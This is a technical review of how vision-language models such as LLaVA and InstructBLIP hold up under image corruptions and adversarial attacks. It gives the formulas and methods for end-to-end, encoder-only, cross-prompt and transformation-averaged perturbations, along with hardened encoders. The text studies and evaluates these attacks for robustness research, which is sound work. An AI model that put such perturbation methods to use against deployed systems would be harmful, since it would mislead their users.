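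The PNP figure is probably an artefact. According to the supplement to *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, PNP's error rate jumps from 35% on clean images to 57–60% at the mildest level of every corruption, even a slight change in brightness, and then rises slowly at higher levels. This suggests that something other than the corruption differed between the clean and corrupted runs. Without PNP, the models lose 21% of their accuracy with shot noise (random grain), 20% with zoom blur and 2% with brightness changes.

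In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models across Distribution Shifts and Augmentations*, Verma, Saeidi and colleagues altered the questions as well as the images. They tested InstructBLIP, LLaMA-Adapter-V2 and LLaVA on VQA v2 and on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, and used a language model to judge the answers. They describe Gaussian noise in the abstract as the most harmful of six image alterations, but in their results, blurring with a low-pass filter did more damage. On VQA v2, the filter lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 73.3% to 54.1%, while Gaussian noise lowered it from 73.2% to 65.2%.

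The altered questions were yes/no questions joined with "and" and "or", some of them negated. On the most complex combinations from VQA v2, LLaMA-Adapter-V2's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 66.7% for "yes" and 3.0% for "no". The correct answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 66.7% and 0%. The model was evidently answering "yes" to almost everything. This is a failure of logic more than of robustness, because the combined questions are harder than the originals and often have different answers.

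### VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues built a much broader test, VLM-RobustBench, with 49 ways of altering an image. These include most of ImageNet-C's corruptions, along with rotations, colour changes, covered areas, watermarks and changes of resolution. Forty-two come in mild, medium and severe versions and the other seven have only one version, which makes 133 settings.

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 models with public weights, from 4 to 30 billion parameters, on 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. The main results come from the nine models that answered directly with a letter. The other two are "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning first. In a version of the paper for the ICML conference, the researchers extended the test to 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reported the same overall pattern.

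The table gives the average drop on MMBench, in percentage points, for two of the model families.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL: mild / medium / severe | InternVL3.5: mild / medium / severe |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
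| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

Resampling and geometric distortion caused the largest drops. Severe upsampling, which enlarges the image sixfold, lowered Molmo2-8B's score by 33.9 points, the most in the study. Elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture, caused a drop nearly as large. Among the on/off alterations, turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1.

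The upsampling result is hard to interpret because the published settings give only the scale factor. Enlarging a picture doesn't by itself remove anything from it, and the four families lost only 5–10 points when pictures were shrunk to 15% of their width and height, which discards about 98% of the pixels. The damage from upsampling must therefore depend on what happens to the picture after it is enlarged. If the code crops it back to its original size, for example, most of the scene disappears and many questions become unanswerable.

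Larger models were not consistently more robust. On MMBench, the Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters lost 1.9, 2.5 and 1.7 points on average. On MMMU-Pro, the largest lost 2.1 points, while the 8-billion-parameter model lost 0.5 and the 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.5. But the largest model benefits most from the images on MMMU-Pro, with a visual gain of 17.0 points against 11.4 and 7.1 for the others, so degrading the images can lower its score more.

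Saxena and colleagues also computed ImageNet-C's mean corruption error on MMBench, using Gemma-3-12B as the reference model. Qwen3-VL-30B had the best (lowest) score, 62.9%. It already makes 63% as many errors as Gemma on clean images, so its score mostly reflects its clean accuracy, as ResNet-50's did.

### Does a more severe corruption make questions harder?

Severity levels are useful only if a higher level usually makes the task harder. Saxena and colleagues argue that this is not the case for multimodal models. In their main example, severe darkening lowered MMBench scores by an average of 1.6 points across nine models, while mild glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1.

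That comparison is between two different corruptions, however, and ImageNet-C does not treat their levels as equivalent, which is why its score divides by AlexNet's errors. Darkening also looks worse to a person than it is for a computer, because the severe version divides every pixel value by ten, which leaves about 26 of the original 256 levels and keeps the pattern of light and dark.

The assumption that matters is that each corruption gets harder as its severity rises. Saxena and colleagues tested this in two ways for every combination of model and corruption. They counted a violation if the mild version caused a larger performance drop than the medium one, or the medium one a larger drop than the severe one. They also computed the rank correlation between severity and performance drop, which is 1 when the order is perfect and averages 0 when it is random.

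| | Violations | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 30.2% | 0.71 |
| MMMU-Pro | 56.1% | 0.34 |

They say that these violations reflect true model behaviour because every alteration is deterministic. But fixing the random seeds only makes the results repeatable. With a few hundred questions, chance still affects which version of a nearly harmless corruption appears worst.

Suppose a corruption has no real effect at any level. Its three drops then differ only by chance, all six orders are equally likely, and five of them count as violations. If a share $s$ of the pairings are like this and the rest are perfectly ordered, then

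$$\text{violation rate} = \tfrac{5}{6}s, \qquad \text{average correlation} = 1 - s$$

With $s = 0.67$, this gives 56% and 0.33, almost exactly the MMMU-Pro results. With $s = 0.36$, it gives 30% and 0.64, fairly close to those for MMBench. Harmless corruptions could therefore account for most of the violations, although the match doesn't prove that they do.

Ishmam and colleagues' larger question set supports this reading. In the supplement to *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, accuracy never rises from one severity level to the next for any of the 84 model-corruption pairs. Even in VLM-RobustBench, severity matters a great deal overall. On MMBench, 80% of the mild results were improvements or drops of one point or less, compared with 25% of the severe ones.

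Glass blur is an exception. Its mild version did more harm than its severe one in all four model families on MMBench, and the average order was also reversed on MMMU-Pro. The corruption itself may be the cause. Glass blur normally smooths a picture and also swaps neighbouring pixels, but the only setting Saxena and colleagues list for it is the amount of smoothing. If the swapping stayed the same at every level, extra smoothing would partly hide it, so the "severe" version could do less damage.

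*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a benchmark called BENCH-C, which keeps only questions whose predictions change when the image is corrupted. This selection reduces measurement noise and makes differences between corruptions easier to detect, but it also makes the average drop larger than it would be on ordinary questions.

### Are image patches to blame?

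Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models are fragile because their vision encoders cut each image into small square patches. Glass blur and elastic distortion rearrange the details inside a patch, so it no longer resembles the patches the encoder was trained on. Darkening and JPEG compression leave those details roughly in place. They did not test this hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed.

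Classifiers that don't divide images into patches have similar weaknesses. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, ResNet-50, which uses sliding filters, made 89% as many errors as AlexNet under glass blur and 85% as many under elastic distortion, but only 57% as many under changes in brightness. These ratios measure improvement over AlexNet rather than absolute difficulty, but they suggest that local distortion was already a persistent problem before patch-based encoders became common.

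The models are not fragile to every spatial change either. Severe rotation, by 30 degrees, was not among the five worst alterations for any of the nine models on MMBench. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, shuffled patches of photographs and asked LLaVA-NeXT to name the object. Its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, compared with 15.1 when they reduced the photographs to outlines. For naming objects, at least, the detail inside a patch may matter more than where the patch is, which fits a narrower version of the hypothesis.

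The encoder's design seems to matter. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Tu and colleagues of 84 CLIP models, in which the encoder's architecture strongly affected its sensitivity to blur. Researchers could test the patch hypothesis directly by attaching a patch-based encoder and a filter-based one to the same language model, training both systems on the same data and comparing how much their performance drops.

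### When the alteration changes the right answer

A corruption test assumes that altering an image does not change the right answer. This assumption is usually safe for a classifier, because a mirrored or colour-inverted sheep is still a sheep. In visual question answering, however, a question may be about the property that was altered, so the right answer can change.

| Alteration | Questions whose answer may change |
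|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | Which of two things is on the left |
| Vertical flip | What is above or below something |
| Colour inversion, channel swap, hue shift, solarisation | What colour something is |
| Greyscale | What colour something is, or whether the picture is in colour |
| Covering part of the image | How many there are, or whether something is present |

Saxena and colleagues marked every reply against the answer for the unaltered picture. If 5% of the questions asked which of two things is on the left, a model that answered every question correctly before and after the picture was mirrored would appear to lose 5 points. Horizontal flips lowered MMBench scores by 6.9 points, and nobody can tell how much of that drop came from wrong answers without checking the questions. Questions about image style, such as whether a picture is a photograph or a painting, had the largest average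 drop of any MMBench category, at 5.3 points. Some alterations may well have changed the style, and therefore the correct answer.

The same problem affects the results for colour inversion, which lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench and 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues conclude that colour matters for perception but not for reasoning. MMBench may instead have more questions whose answers change when the colours do.

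An answer key written for the original images can also reward mistakes on corrupted ones, which is why Ishmam and colleagues left greyscale images out of their results. In an example in the supplement to *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, ViLT answers that a tree in a grey photograph is green. This would earn full marks because the original key lists "green", while "gray" would earn none. The supplement also notes that severe corruption can occasionally make a question unanswerable even for people, in which case the best reply is to say so.

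For each alteration, testers can remove or relabel the questions whose correct answers it changes. The findings on noise, mild blur and JPEG compression need little correction, because these alterations rarely change what a picture shows. The findings on flips and colour inversion should not count as error rates until testers have corrected the affected questions.

### Changing only the task

Comparing VLM-RobustBench with ImageNet-C can't show whether answering questions makes a model more or less robust than classifying does, because the images, encoders and severity settings all differ. Even a blur with the same radius in pixels is milder on a larger photograph. A strict comparison would keep all three the same and change only the task.

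Chandhok and colleagues came close to making this comparison. They applied seven corruptions, including noise, blur and snow, to photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard object recognition dataset, and measured the same model's accuracy at its vision encoder and at its output. To test the encoder, they trained a linear probe to classify the objects from its vectors. To test the output, they asked the model to name the central object from a list of choices.

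| Model | Encoder probe: clean → corrupted | Written answer: clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8% → 90.8% | 90.2% → 87.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 97.3% → 89.7% | 94.1% → 87.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0% → 95.3% | 70.0% → 69.5% |

The written answers lost less accuracy than the probes (2.8 points against 6.0 in LLaVA-1.5, and 6.8 against 7.6 in LLaVA-NeXT), but they were still less accurate on the corrupted images. Chandhok and colleagues think the written answers only appear more robust, because some of the visual information never reaches them. The written answers also started from a lower accuracy, so they had less accuracy to lose.

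Another weakness of the comparison is that the classifier's probe may be unusually sensitive to corruption because it was fitted to one set of training images. Both tasks are object recognition, so the results don't show how corruption affects counting or reading.

Ishmam and colleagues partly fill that gap by comparing question types under the same models and corruptions. In the supplement to *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, average accuracy on "What color is" questions was 75.8% under elastic distortion and 59.7% under changed saturation. On "How many" questions the order was reversed, at 46.6% under elastic distortion and 49.9% under changed saturation. No single ranking of corruptions can therefore hold for question answering in general. This reversal has no counterpart in image classification, where the question is always the same.

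### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that reasons before it answers might use the undamaged parts of an image to work out the rest. Saxena and colleagues tested this with two sizes of Qwen3-VL. They compared the models' direct answers with their answers when told to think step by step, and with answers from the separately trained Thinking versions. The table shows clean accuracy and, in brackets, the average drop in points over all 133 settings.

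| Model and mode | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 88.4% (1.9) | 31.5% (−0.5) |
| 4B, step by step | 86.9% (2.5) | 32.1% (1.3) |
| 4B, Thinking | 89.3% (1.8) | 43.5% (2.5) |
| 8B, direct | 90.2% (2.5) | 35.2% (0.5) |
| 8B, step by step | 89.6% (3.2) | 42.0% (3.1) |
| 8B, Thinking | 91.1% (3.0) | 50.0% (3.8) |

Reasoning increased the average drop in accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons with direct answers. For the 8B model, the worst drop on MMMU-Pro grew even more, from 9.0 points with the direct version to 23.1 with the Thinking version. The Thinking version was still far more accurate on the altered images, averaging about 46% against 35%. It probably loses more because it gets more information from the unaltered images. A no-image baseline for the Thinking version would test this, but the published results don't include one.

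*Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) found the same pattern in models that crop or mark up the image as part of their reasoning. Across 12 corruptions and four VQA datasets, these models were more accurate than standard ones on both clean and corrupted images, but corruption reduced their accuracy more. Adding a separate object detector to locate the relevant regions made their reasoning more stable.

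*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that long reasoning can also draw a model's attention away from the image and towards its own text. This could explain why extra reasoning doesn't make up for the damage to the image, but not why it would lead to a larger drop, since a model that relies less on the image should lose less when the image is damaged.

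*Robust-R1* (2025) trains a model to reason about image corruption before it answers. The model identifies the type and strength of the corruption, works out how it affects the content, and reconstructs what the clean image would have shown. To save computation, it writes less reasoning for clear images than for heavily corrupted ones.

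## Why can a model answer correctly after its vision encoder has been fooled?

LLaVA-1.5 can look fairly robust to adversarial perturbations or not robust at all, depending on how the attacker computes them. When Cui and colleagues attacked only its vision encoder, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 78.4% to 67.4%. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked a smaller version of the model end to end, with half that budget, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 0.0%.

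Most correct answers after an encoder-only attack have explanations other than robustness. The question may be about something the attack didn't affect, the text may reveal the answer, or the language model may receive visual details that the attack barely changed.

### One kind of attack, three tasks

Cui and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 (with a 13-billion-parameter language model), BLIP2 and InstructBLIP. BLIP2 and InstructBLIP use EVA-CLIP, a relative of CLIP's encoder, with a Q-former between the encoder and the language model.

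The photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The researchers computed a perturbation for each photograph that made the encoder's vector match other labels better than the correct one. They used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and ran it for 20 steps at a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps at 51/255. They then asked each model to name the main object in the perturbed photograph and, separately, to answer the VQA v2 questions about it.

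For a caption test, they instead attacked the match between the photograph and its five human captions. They asked the model for a short caption and checked whether the most similar human caption in the dataset belonged to that photograph.

| APGD attack on the encoder | Clean | Budget 8/255 | Budget 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, choosing the COCO label | 89.2% | 30.0% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA, naming the main object | 87.5% | 52.1% | 8.1% |
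| LLaVA, caption retrieval | 36.6% | 15.7% | 7.9% |
| LLaVA, VQA v2 | 78.4% | 67.4% | 44.6% |

Viewers would hardly notice the changes at 8/255, but those at 51/255 are obvious. At 8/255, CLIP lost 66% of its accuracy on the labels, while LLaVA lost 41% at naming objects and only 14% on VQA v2. BLIP2 and InstructBLIP also held up best on VQA v2, where they lost 22% each. They lost about 85% in caption retrieval, so adding a language model alone does not protect against a damaged image.

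Cui and colleagues give two reasons for the better results on VQA. Many questions are about something other than what the attack targeted, and a question's text can supply context that makes up for the damage.

### Questions about something else

Cui and colleagues found evidence for a mismatch between question and target by comparing types of question. LLaVA's accuracy fell most on questions asking what room, animal or colour a picture shows, and much less on questions beginning with words such as "is", "has" or "can", which they argue usually concern peripheral parts of the scene. In one of their examples, LLaVA could still tell whether a photograph was taken at sunset but got the colour of the plane in it wrong.

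However, questions beginning with "is" or "can" usually call for a yes or no, and a model that guesses gets about half of those right. Accuracy on them would fall less even if the attack targeted every question equally. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack of that kind on InstructBLIP, using 32 photographs with 50 questions each and computing each photograph's perturbation end to end against all 50 of its questions. Accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 94.3% to 71.1%, while accuracy on open questions, excluding those about numbers, fell from 67.0% to 17.6%. The pattern by question type is therefore weak evidence for a mismatch.

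A more direct test keeps the model and the attack budget fixed and changes only the task being attacked. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, using end-to-end attacks at 4/255. The caption column gives CIDEr, a score that measures similarity to human captions and can exceed 100. OK-VQA questions need outside knowledge.

| Attack computed against | Captions (CIDEr) | VQA v2 | OK-VQA |
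|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5% | 58.9% |
| Captions | 13.1 | 45.9% | 25.7% |
| VQA v2 answers | 58.5 | 25.3% | 41.7% |
| OK-VQA answers | 43.8 | 53.3% | 14.6% |

Each attack did by far the most harm to the task it targeted, so the mismatch that Cui and colleagues describe is real, but its size varies. For each of the two question sets, attacking the captions did more harm than attacking the answers to the other set, perhaps because a caption mentions several of the things people ask about.

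### Answers that the text supplies

LLaVA's resilience was most striking on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions that often include an explanatory passage. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 69.8%. At the larger budget it was still 68.2%, although CLIP could then match almost none of the pictures to their descriptions.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a model can often answer these questions from the text alone. If so, damage to the image can't lower the score much, and the result is weak evidence of robustness. A no-image baseline would show how much of the 71.6% depends on the pictures, but the study doesn't include one.

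The same problem affects VQA v2 to a lesser degree. Goyal and colleagues' question-only system scored 43.0% on that dataset, and LLaVA's 44.6% under the stronger attack is barely higher. If LLaVA's own no-image baseline were also 43.0%, its visual gain would be 35.4 points, and the attack at 8/255 would have removed

$$\frac{78.4 - 67.4}{78.4 - 43.0} = 31\%$$

of it, not 14%. At 51/255 the share would be 95%, about the same as the 91% of its accuracy that LLaVA lost at naming objects. The baseline comes from a different and much older system, so these percentages are rough. Still, they suggest that much of the apparent advantage of question answering comes from answers LLaVA could have guessed.

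To test the effect of context directly, Cui and colleagues went back to the task of naming the main object. They had LLaVA write a one-sentence description of each class, then added the correct class's description to the prompt.

| APGD attack, description in the prompt | Clean | Budget 8/255 | Budget 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 93.7% | 72.6% | 37.7% |
| BLIP2 | 97.7% | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 88.9% | 68.7% | 89.2% |

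All three models did far better at 8/255 with the description than without it. But the description was of the correct object, and BLIP2 scored higher with an attacked image than with a clean one. Cui and colleagues suggest that BLIP2 and InstructBLIP were ignoring the attacked image and taking the answer from the description. This is the most likely explanation, since EVA-CLIP's own accuracy had fallen to 0.01%. The experiment shows that these models can name an object from a description of it. Showing that context helps them recover visual information would require comparing these scores with scores for the same prompts without an image, or with descriptions of the wrong object.

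Query decomposition, a proposed defence, avoids revealing the answer by asking about each of 20 candidate classes. Each question includes a description of the class and asks whether that object is in the picture. The method then selects the class with the most confident "yes". On COCO, LLaVA's accuracy with this method fell from 98.4% to 67.0% at 8/255, a relative loss of 32%, compared with 41% when it was asked to name the object. Part of the improvement may come from the shorter list of candidates, because a model that can still rule out most of 20 classes has few left to choose from.

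### A wrong label with the details intact

Neither mismatch nor context explains the results of another attack in the same study. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change to the image, just enough to produce a wrong label. In its stronger setting, it reduced CLIP's accuracy on the COCO labels to 0.04%. LLaVA still named the main object in 77.1% of the same photographs, down from 87.5%. The question was about what the attack had targeted, and the prompt contained no description.

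The reason probably lies in what the attack tries to achieve. Besides the size of the change, it minimises the penalty

$$\max\Big(s_y - \max_{k \neq y} s_k,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $s_k$ is the match between the image and label $k$, and $y$ is the correct label. Cui and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0, so the penalty stops falling as soon as any wrong label matches better than the right one. The attack then has no reason to do further damage. A photograph of a sheep may end up slightly closer to "goat" than to "sheep" while its vectors still contain nearly everything that distinguishes a sheep.

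An encoder that picks the wrong label may therefore still have the information needed for the right one. But the effect depends on the model. Under the same attack, BLIP2's accuracy fell to 58.9% and InstructBLIP's to 31.9%.

These attacks also target the single vector that CLIP classifies with, which comes from an extra token called the class token. LLaVA's language model instead reads the encoder's patch vectors, which the attacks change only as a side effect.

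Mei and colleagues estimate how large that side effect can be. If $\Delta z_{\text{class}}$ is the change in the class token and $\Delta z_{\text{patch}}$ the resulting change in all the patch vectors together, they derive

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta z_{\text{patch}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta z_{\text{class}} \rVert} \le \frac{3 + \varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of patches and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. With 256 patches, the change in the patch vectors is at most about a fifth as large. The derivation assumes that the encoder's attention is spread almost evenly over the patches, a considerable simplification, so their experiment is better evidence. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attacking the class token at 4/255 lowered VQA v2 accuracy from 74.5% to 50.0%. Attacking the patch vectors lowered it to 38.4%, and attacking both together to 42.0%.

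The ranking of attacks can reverse when the task is classification. Mei and colleagues tested a smaller CLIP model on 12 classification datasets, where its average clean accuracy was 58.8%. Accuracy fell to 1.3% when the attack targeted the match between image and label, and to 7.3% when it targeted the patch vectors. An attack that is nearly ideal for testing a classifier can therefore be a poor test of a multimodal model with the same kind of encoder.

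### The same model under an end-to-end attack

Schlarmann and colleagues wanted to compare the original CLIP encoder with hardened versions called TeCoA and FARE, so they needed an attack strong enough to break the undefended model. For each VQA question, they ran 100 steps of APGD against each of the five most common human answers. They dropped a question once the model's score on it reached zero, and attacked the remaining ones at higher numerical precision. Finally, they tried to make the model output "Maybe" or "Word", which are both unlikely to score.

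An end-to-end attack left LLaVA-1.5-7B with 2.9% accuracy on VQA v2 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.0% at 4/255. Withholding the image would lower accuracy much less, because the model could still guess that a banana is yellow. The attack can drive accuracy below this no-image baseline because it also steers the model away from answers it could have guessed.

The two studies differ in several ways, and some of the differences matter much more than others:

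- Cui and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and Schlarmann and colleagues the 7-billion one. Size is unlikely to explain the gap. Mei and colleagues ran four attacks on both versions at 4/255, and their VQA v2 scores differed by less than one point for three attacks and by 0.1 points for the fourth.
- Schlarmann and colleagues attacked a sample of 500 images. If a model gets none of 500 questions right, its true accuracy is very probably below about 0.6%, so the sample is large enough for this purpose.
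- The budget was 8/255 in one study and 4/255 in the other, which should have favoured the attack by Cui and colleagues.
- Cui and colleagues ran a single attack of 20 steps, while Schlarmann and colleagues ran several attacks of 100 steps and kept the worst result.
- One attack worked against the label of the main object and the other against the answer to each question.

The short search was weak even against the encoder. CLIP kept 30.0% of its COCO labels at 8/255, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0.1% or less on all 14 of their classification datasets at only 2/255. The datasets differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

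The results of Mei and colleagues help separate the effect of the target from the effect of the search. All the scores below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQA v2 with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the last is from Schlarmann and colleagues.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5% |
| Encoder only, class token | 50.0% |
| Encoder only, patch vectors | 38.4% |
| End to end, single APGD attack | 25.3% |
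| VT-Attack | 21.4% |
| End to end, several attacks combined | 0.0% |

VT-Attack, an earlier method, targets the encoder's visual features, also uses some text, and runs for 1,000 steps. It did slightly more damage than a single end-to-end attack, so leaving out the language model doesn't always make an attack weak. The choice of target within the encoder and the length of the search can matter as much as including the language model. But only the combined end-to-end attack removed every correct answer.

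Mei and colleagues conclude that attacking the language model as well as the encoder adds little, because including the language model's internal vectors in the attack hardly changed the results and took nearly four times as long. But they tested this on captions, where the encoder-only attack had already lowered the CIDEr score from 115.5 to 7.1, so there was little left to gain. On VQA v2, the gap between 38.4% and 0.0% leaves plenty of room for a better attack.

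A low score under an encoder-only attack shows that an attacker can break the model with just a copy of its vision encoder, without the language model or the question. A high score is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, which can be much lower. LLaVA still gave correct answers to between 21% and 50% of questions under the attacks on its encoder, although its true worst-case accuracy was close to zero.

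### An attack that fits the defence

Researchers learned a similar lesson from classifiers in 2018. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, which Cui and colleagues cite, showed that some defences had seemed to work because they hid the gradients that standard attacks follow. Attacks that accounted for this removed most of the apparent robustness. Since then, a convincing test of a defence has had to include an attack designed for that defence.

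Query decomposition hasn't been shown to withstand an attacker who knows about it. Cui and colleagues computed their perturbations against the encoder's labels, not the 20 yes/no questions used in the method. An attacker who knew about those questions could lower the model's confidence in "yes" for the right object and raise it for a wrong one.

A more recent case is Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Malik found that applying random transformations to an image before the model receives it raised the accuracy of undefended models from near zero to about the level of models with hardened encoders. A perturbation computed for one exact arrangement of pixels may well stop working when that arrangement changes. But an attacker who expects random transformations can compute a perturbation that works on average over them:

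$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[-\log p(a \mid t(x+\delta), q)\big]$$

Here $t$ is a randomly chosen transformation. Malik describes the method as a practical black-box defence, meaning one against attackers with limited knowledge of the system. A claim about attackers who know of the transformations would need results from this kind of averaged attack.

How long the attack searches also matters, even when its target is right. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence at 2/255, they succeeded in 59% of cases after 500 steps and in all of them after 10,000. In another test, on 200 samples from VQA v2, an older end-to-end attack left OpenFlamingo with a hardened encoder at 38.0% accuracy, while their combined attack left it at 26.3%, so the older result alone would have overestimated the defence by almost 12 points.

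### One image, many questions

The 0.0% result assumes that the attacker knows the question, because Schlarmann and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each one. Someone who posts an altered photograph online has to settle on a single perturbation before anyone asks about it. For questions $q_1, \dots, q_n$ about the same image, the two kinds of worst case are related by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta}\, \mathrm{acc}(x+\delta, q_i) \;\le\; \min_{\delta}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{acc}(x+\delta, q_i)$$

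where every $\delta$ stays within the same budget. The left side lets the attacker choose a new perturbation for each question, so it can never be higher than the right side, where one perturbation has to serve for all of them. A classifier has only one question per image, so the two sides are equal.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well a single perturbation works across 50 questions about each photograph. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and their InstructBLIP model scored 78.0% on clean images.

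| Perturbation computed against | Accuracy on all 50 questions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One of the questions, end to end | 57.1% | 208 s |
| All 50 questions, end to end | 42.4% | 7,788 s |
| 25 random questions, end to end | 54.5% | not reported |
| 10 random questions, Q-former output | 44.9% | 387 s |

The random questions came from the whole VQA v2 validation set and mostly had nothing to do with the photograph. In end-to-end attacks, using them left accuracy about 12 points higher than using the real questions. The difference almost disappeared when Zhang and colleagues attacked the output of the Q-former, which extracts visual features using the question as a guide. This attack pushed the Q-former's output for the perturbed image as far as possible from its output for the clean one.

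Zhang and colleagues say they cannot explain why irrelevant questions work so well. One possibility is that the questions hardly matter at that point in the model. A single random question brought accuracy down to 45.7%, nearly as low as ten did, which may mean that the attack damages visual features that all questions share. If so, an attacker who targets those features can still succeed against a model that answers other questions correctly after an attack on one. Mei and colleagues' attack on the patch vectors uses no questions, and the same perturbations reduced performance on captioning, VQA v2 and OK-VQA.

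Another approach keeps the language model in the loop but makes the perturbation work against resistance. The Cross-Prompt Attack, or CroPA, dates from 2024, and Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, reproduced its main results. The attacker wants the model to output a fixed text $T$ whatever the prompt, and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\max_{\delta_q}\; L\big(M(x+\delta,\, q+\delta_q),\, T\big)$$

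The image perturbation $\delta$ makes $T$ more likely, while a second perturbation $\delta_q$ changes the prompt's internal representation to make $T$ less likely. The attacker then discards $\delta_q$ and keeps the perturbed image, which works for many prompts. Mittal and colleagues confirmed that this works better than computing the perturbation over a larger set of prompts, but perturbing 50 images took more than six hours on a large graphics processor.

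Attack success rates from such studies are not comparable with losses of accuracy. When the attacker has no target text, Mittal and colleagues define success as any output that differs from the model's output for the clean image. By that rule, a change from "sheep" to "two sheep" counts as a success, and so does a change from a wrong answer to the right one. For their tests across models, they describe success as the model failing to give the correct output, which is closer to what a VQA score measures.

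Perturbations that work across questions can also help the owner of a photograph. *Leave My Images Alone* (2026) alters images so that multimodal models refuse to analyse them. Since the owner can't know what a stranger will ask, the method relies on stand-in questions, such as what objects an image contains, how many there are and what is happening. A language model then classifies each reply as a refusal or not. Ordinary VQA scoring would mark both refusals and confident mistakes as wrong, so accuracy could not show whether the protection had worked.

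## Does a vision encoder hardened for classification make the whole model robust?

The end-to-end attack that left LLaVA with no correct answers on VQA v2 could reach the language model only through CLIP's vision encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced that encoder with one hardened by adversarial training and kept the rest of the model unchanged. LLaVA then answered about 31% of the questions correctly under the same kind of attack. But accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs, the usual measure of a hardened classifier, poorly predicted how well the whole model answered questions.

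### Two ways to harden CLIP

TeCoA, a method by Mao and colleagues, treats CLIP as an ImageNet classifier and applies ordinary adversarial training to it. The vision encoder $\phi$ changes during training, while the text vectors $\psi(t_k)$ for the 1,000 class names stay fixed. For a perturbed image $z$ with the correct label $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(y, z) = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\, \psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\, \psi(t_k))}}$$

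FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues proposed as an alternative, uses neither labels nor texts. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{Org}}$, and penalises the new encoder for moving a perturbed image's vector away from the clean image's original vector:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The clean image is within the budget, so an encoder with zero loss would also give every clean image its original vector. LLaVA's projection layer and language model, which were trained on the original vectors, would then need no retraining.

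Schlarmann and colleagues trained both kinds of encoder on ImageNet photographs, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The numbers in TeCoA-2, TeCoA-4, FARE-2 and FARE-4 refer to these budgets. Training took two passes through the data, about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. They retrained the TeCoA models themselves, and their recipe gave a stronger baseline than Mao and colleagues' published model in a test using a smaller encoder and a budget of 1/255. Their version classified 53.2% of attacked ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 35.8% for the published model.

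### Why training on labels distorts the encoder

TeCoA's loss depends only on how well an image matches ImageNet's class names. If two cars of different makes both count as "sports car", nothing in the loss keeps their vectors apart. On StanfordCars, which tests such distinctions, TeCoA-4 has 37.9% accuracy on clean photographs, compared with 77.9% for the original CLIP and 63.8% for FARE-4. Questions about an image can also concern things that ImageNet's labels don't describe, such as counts, colours and positions.

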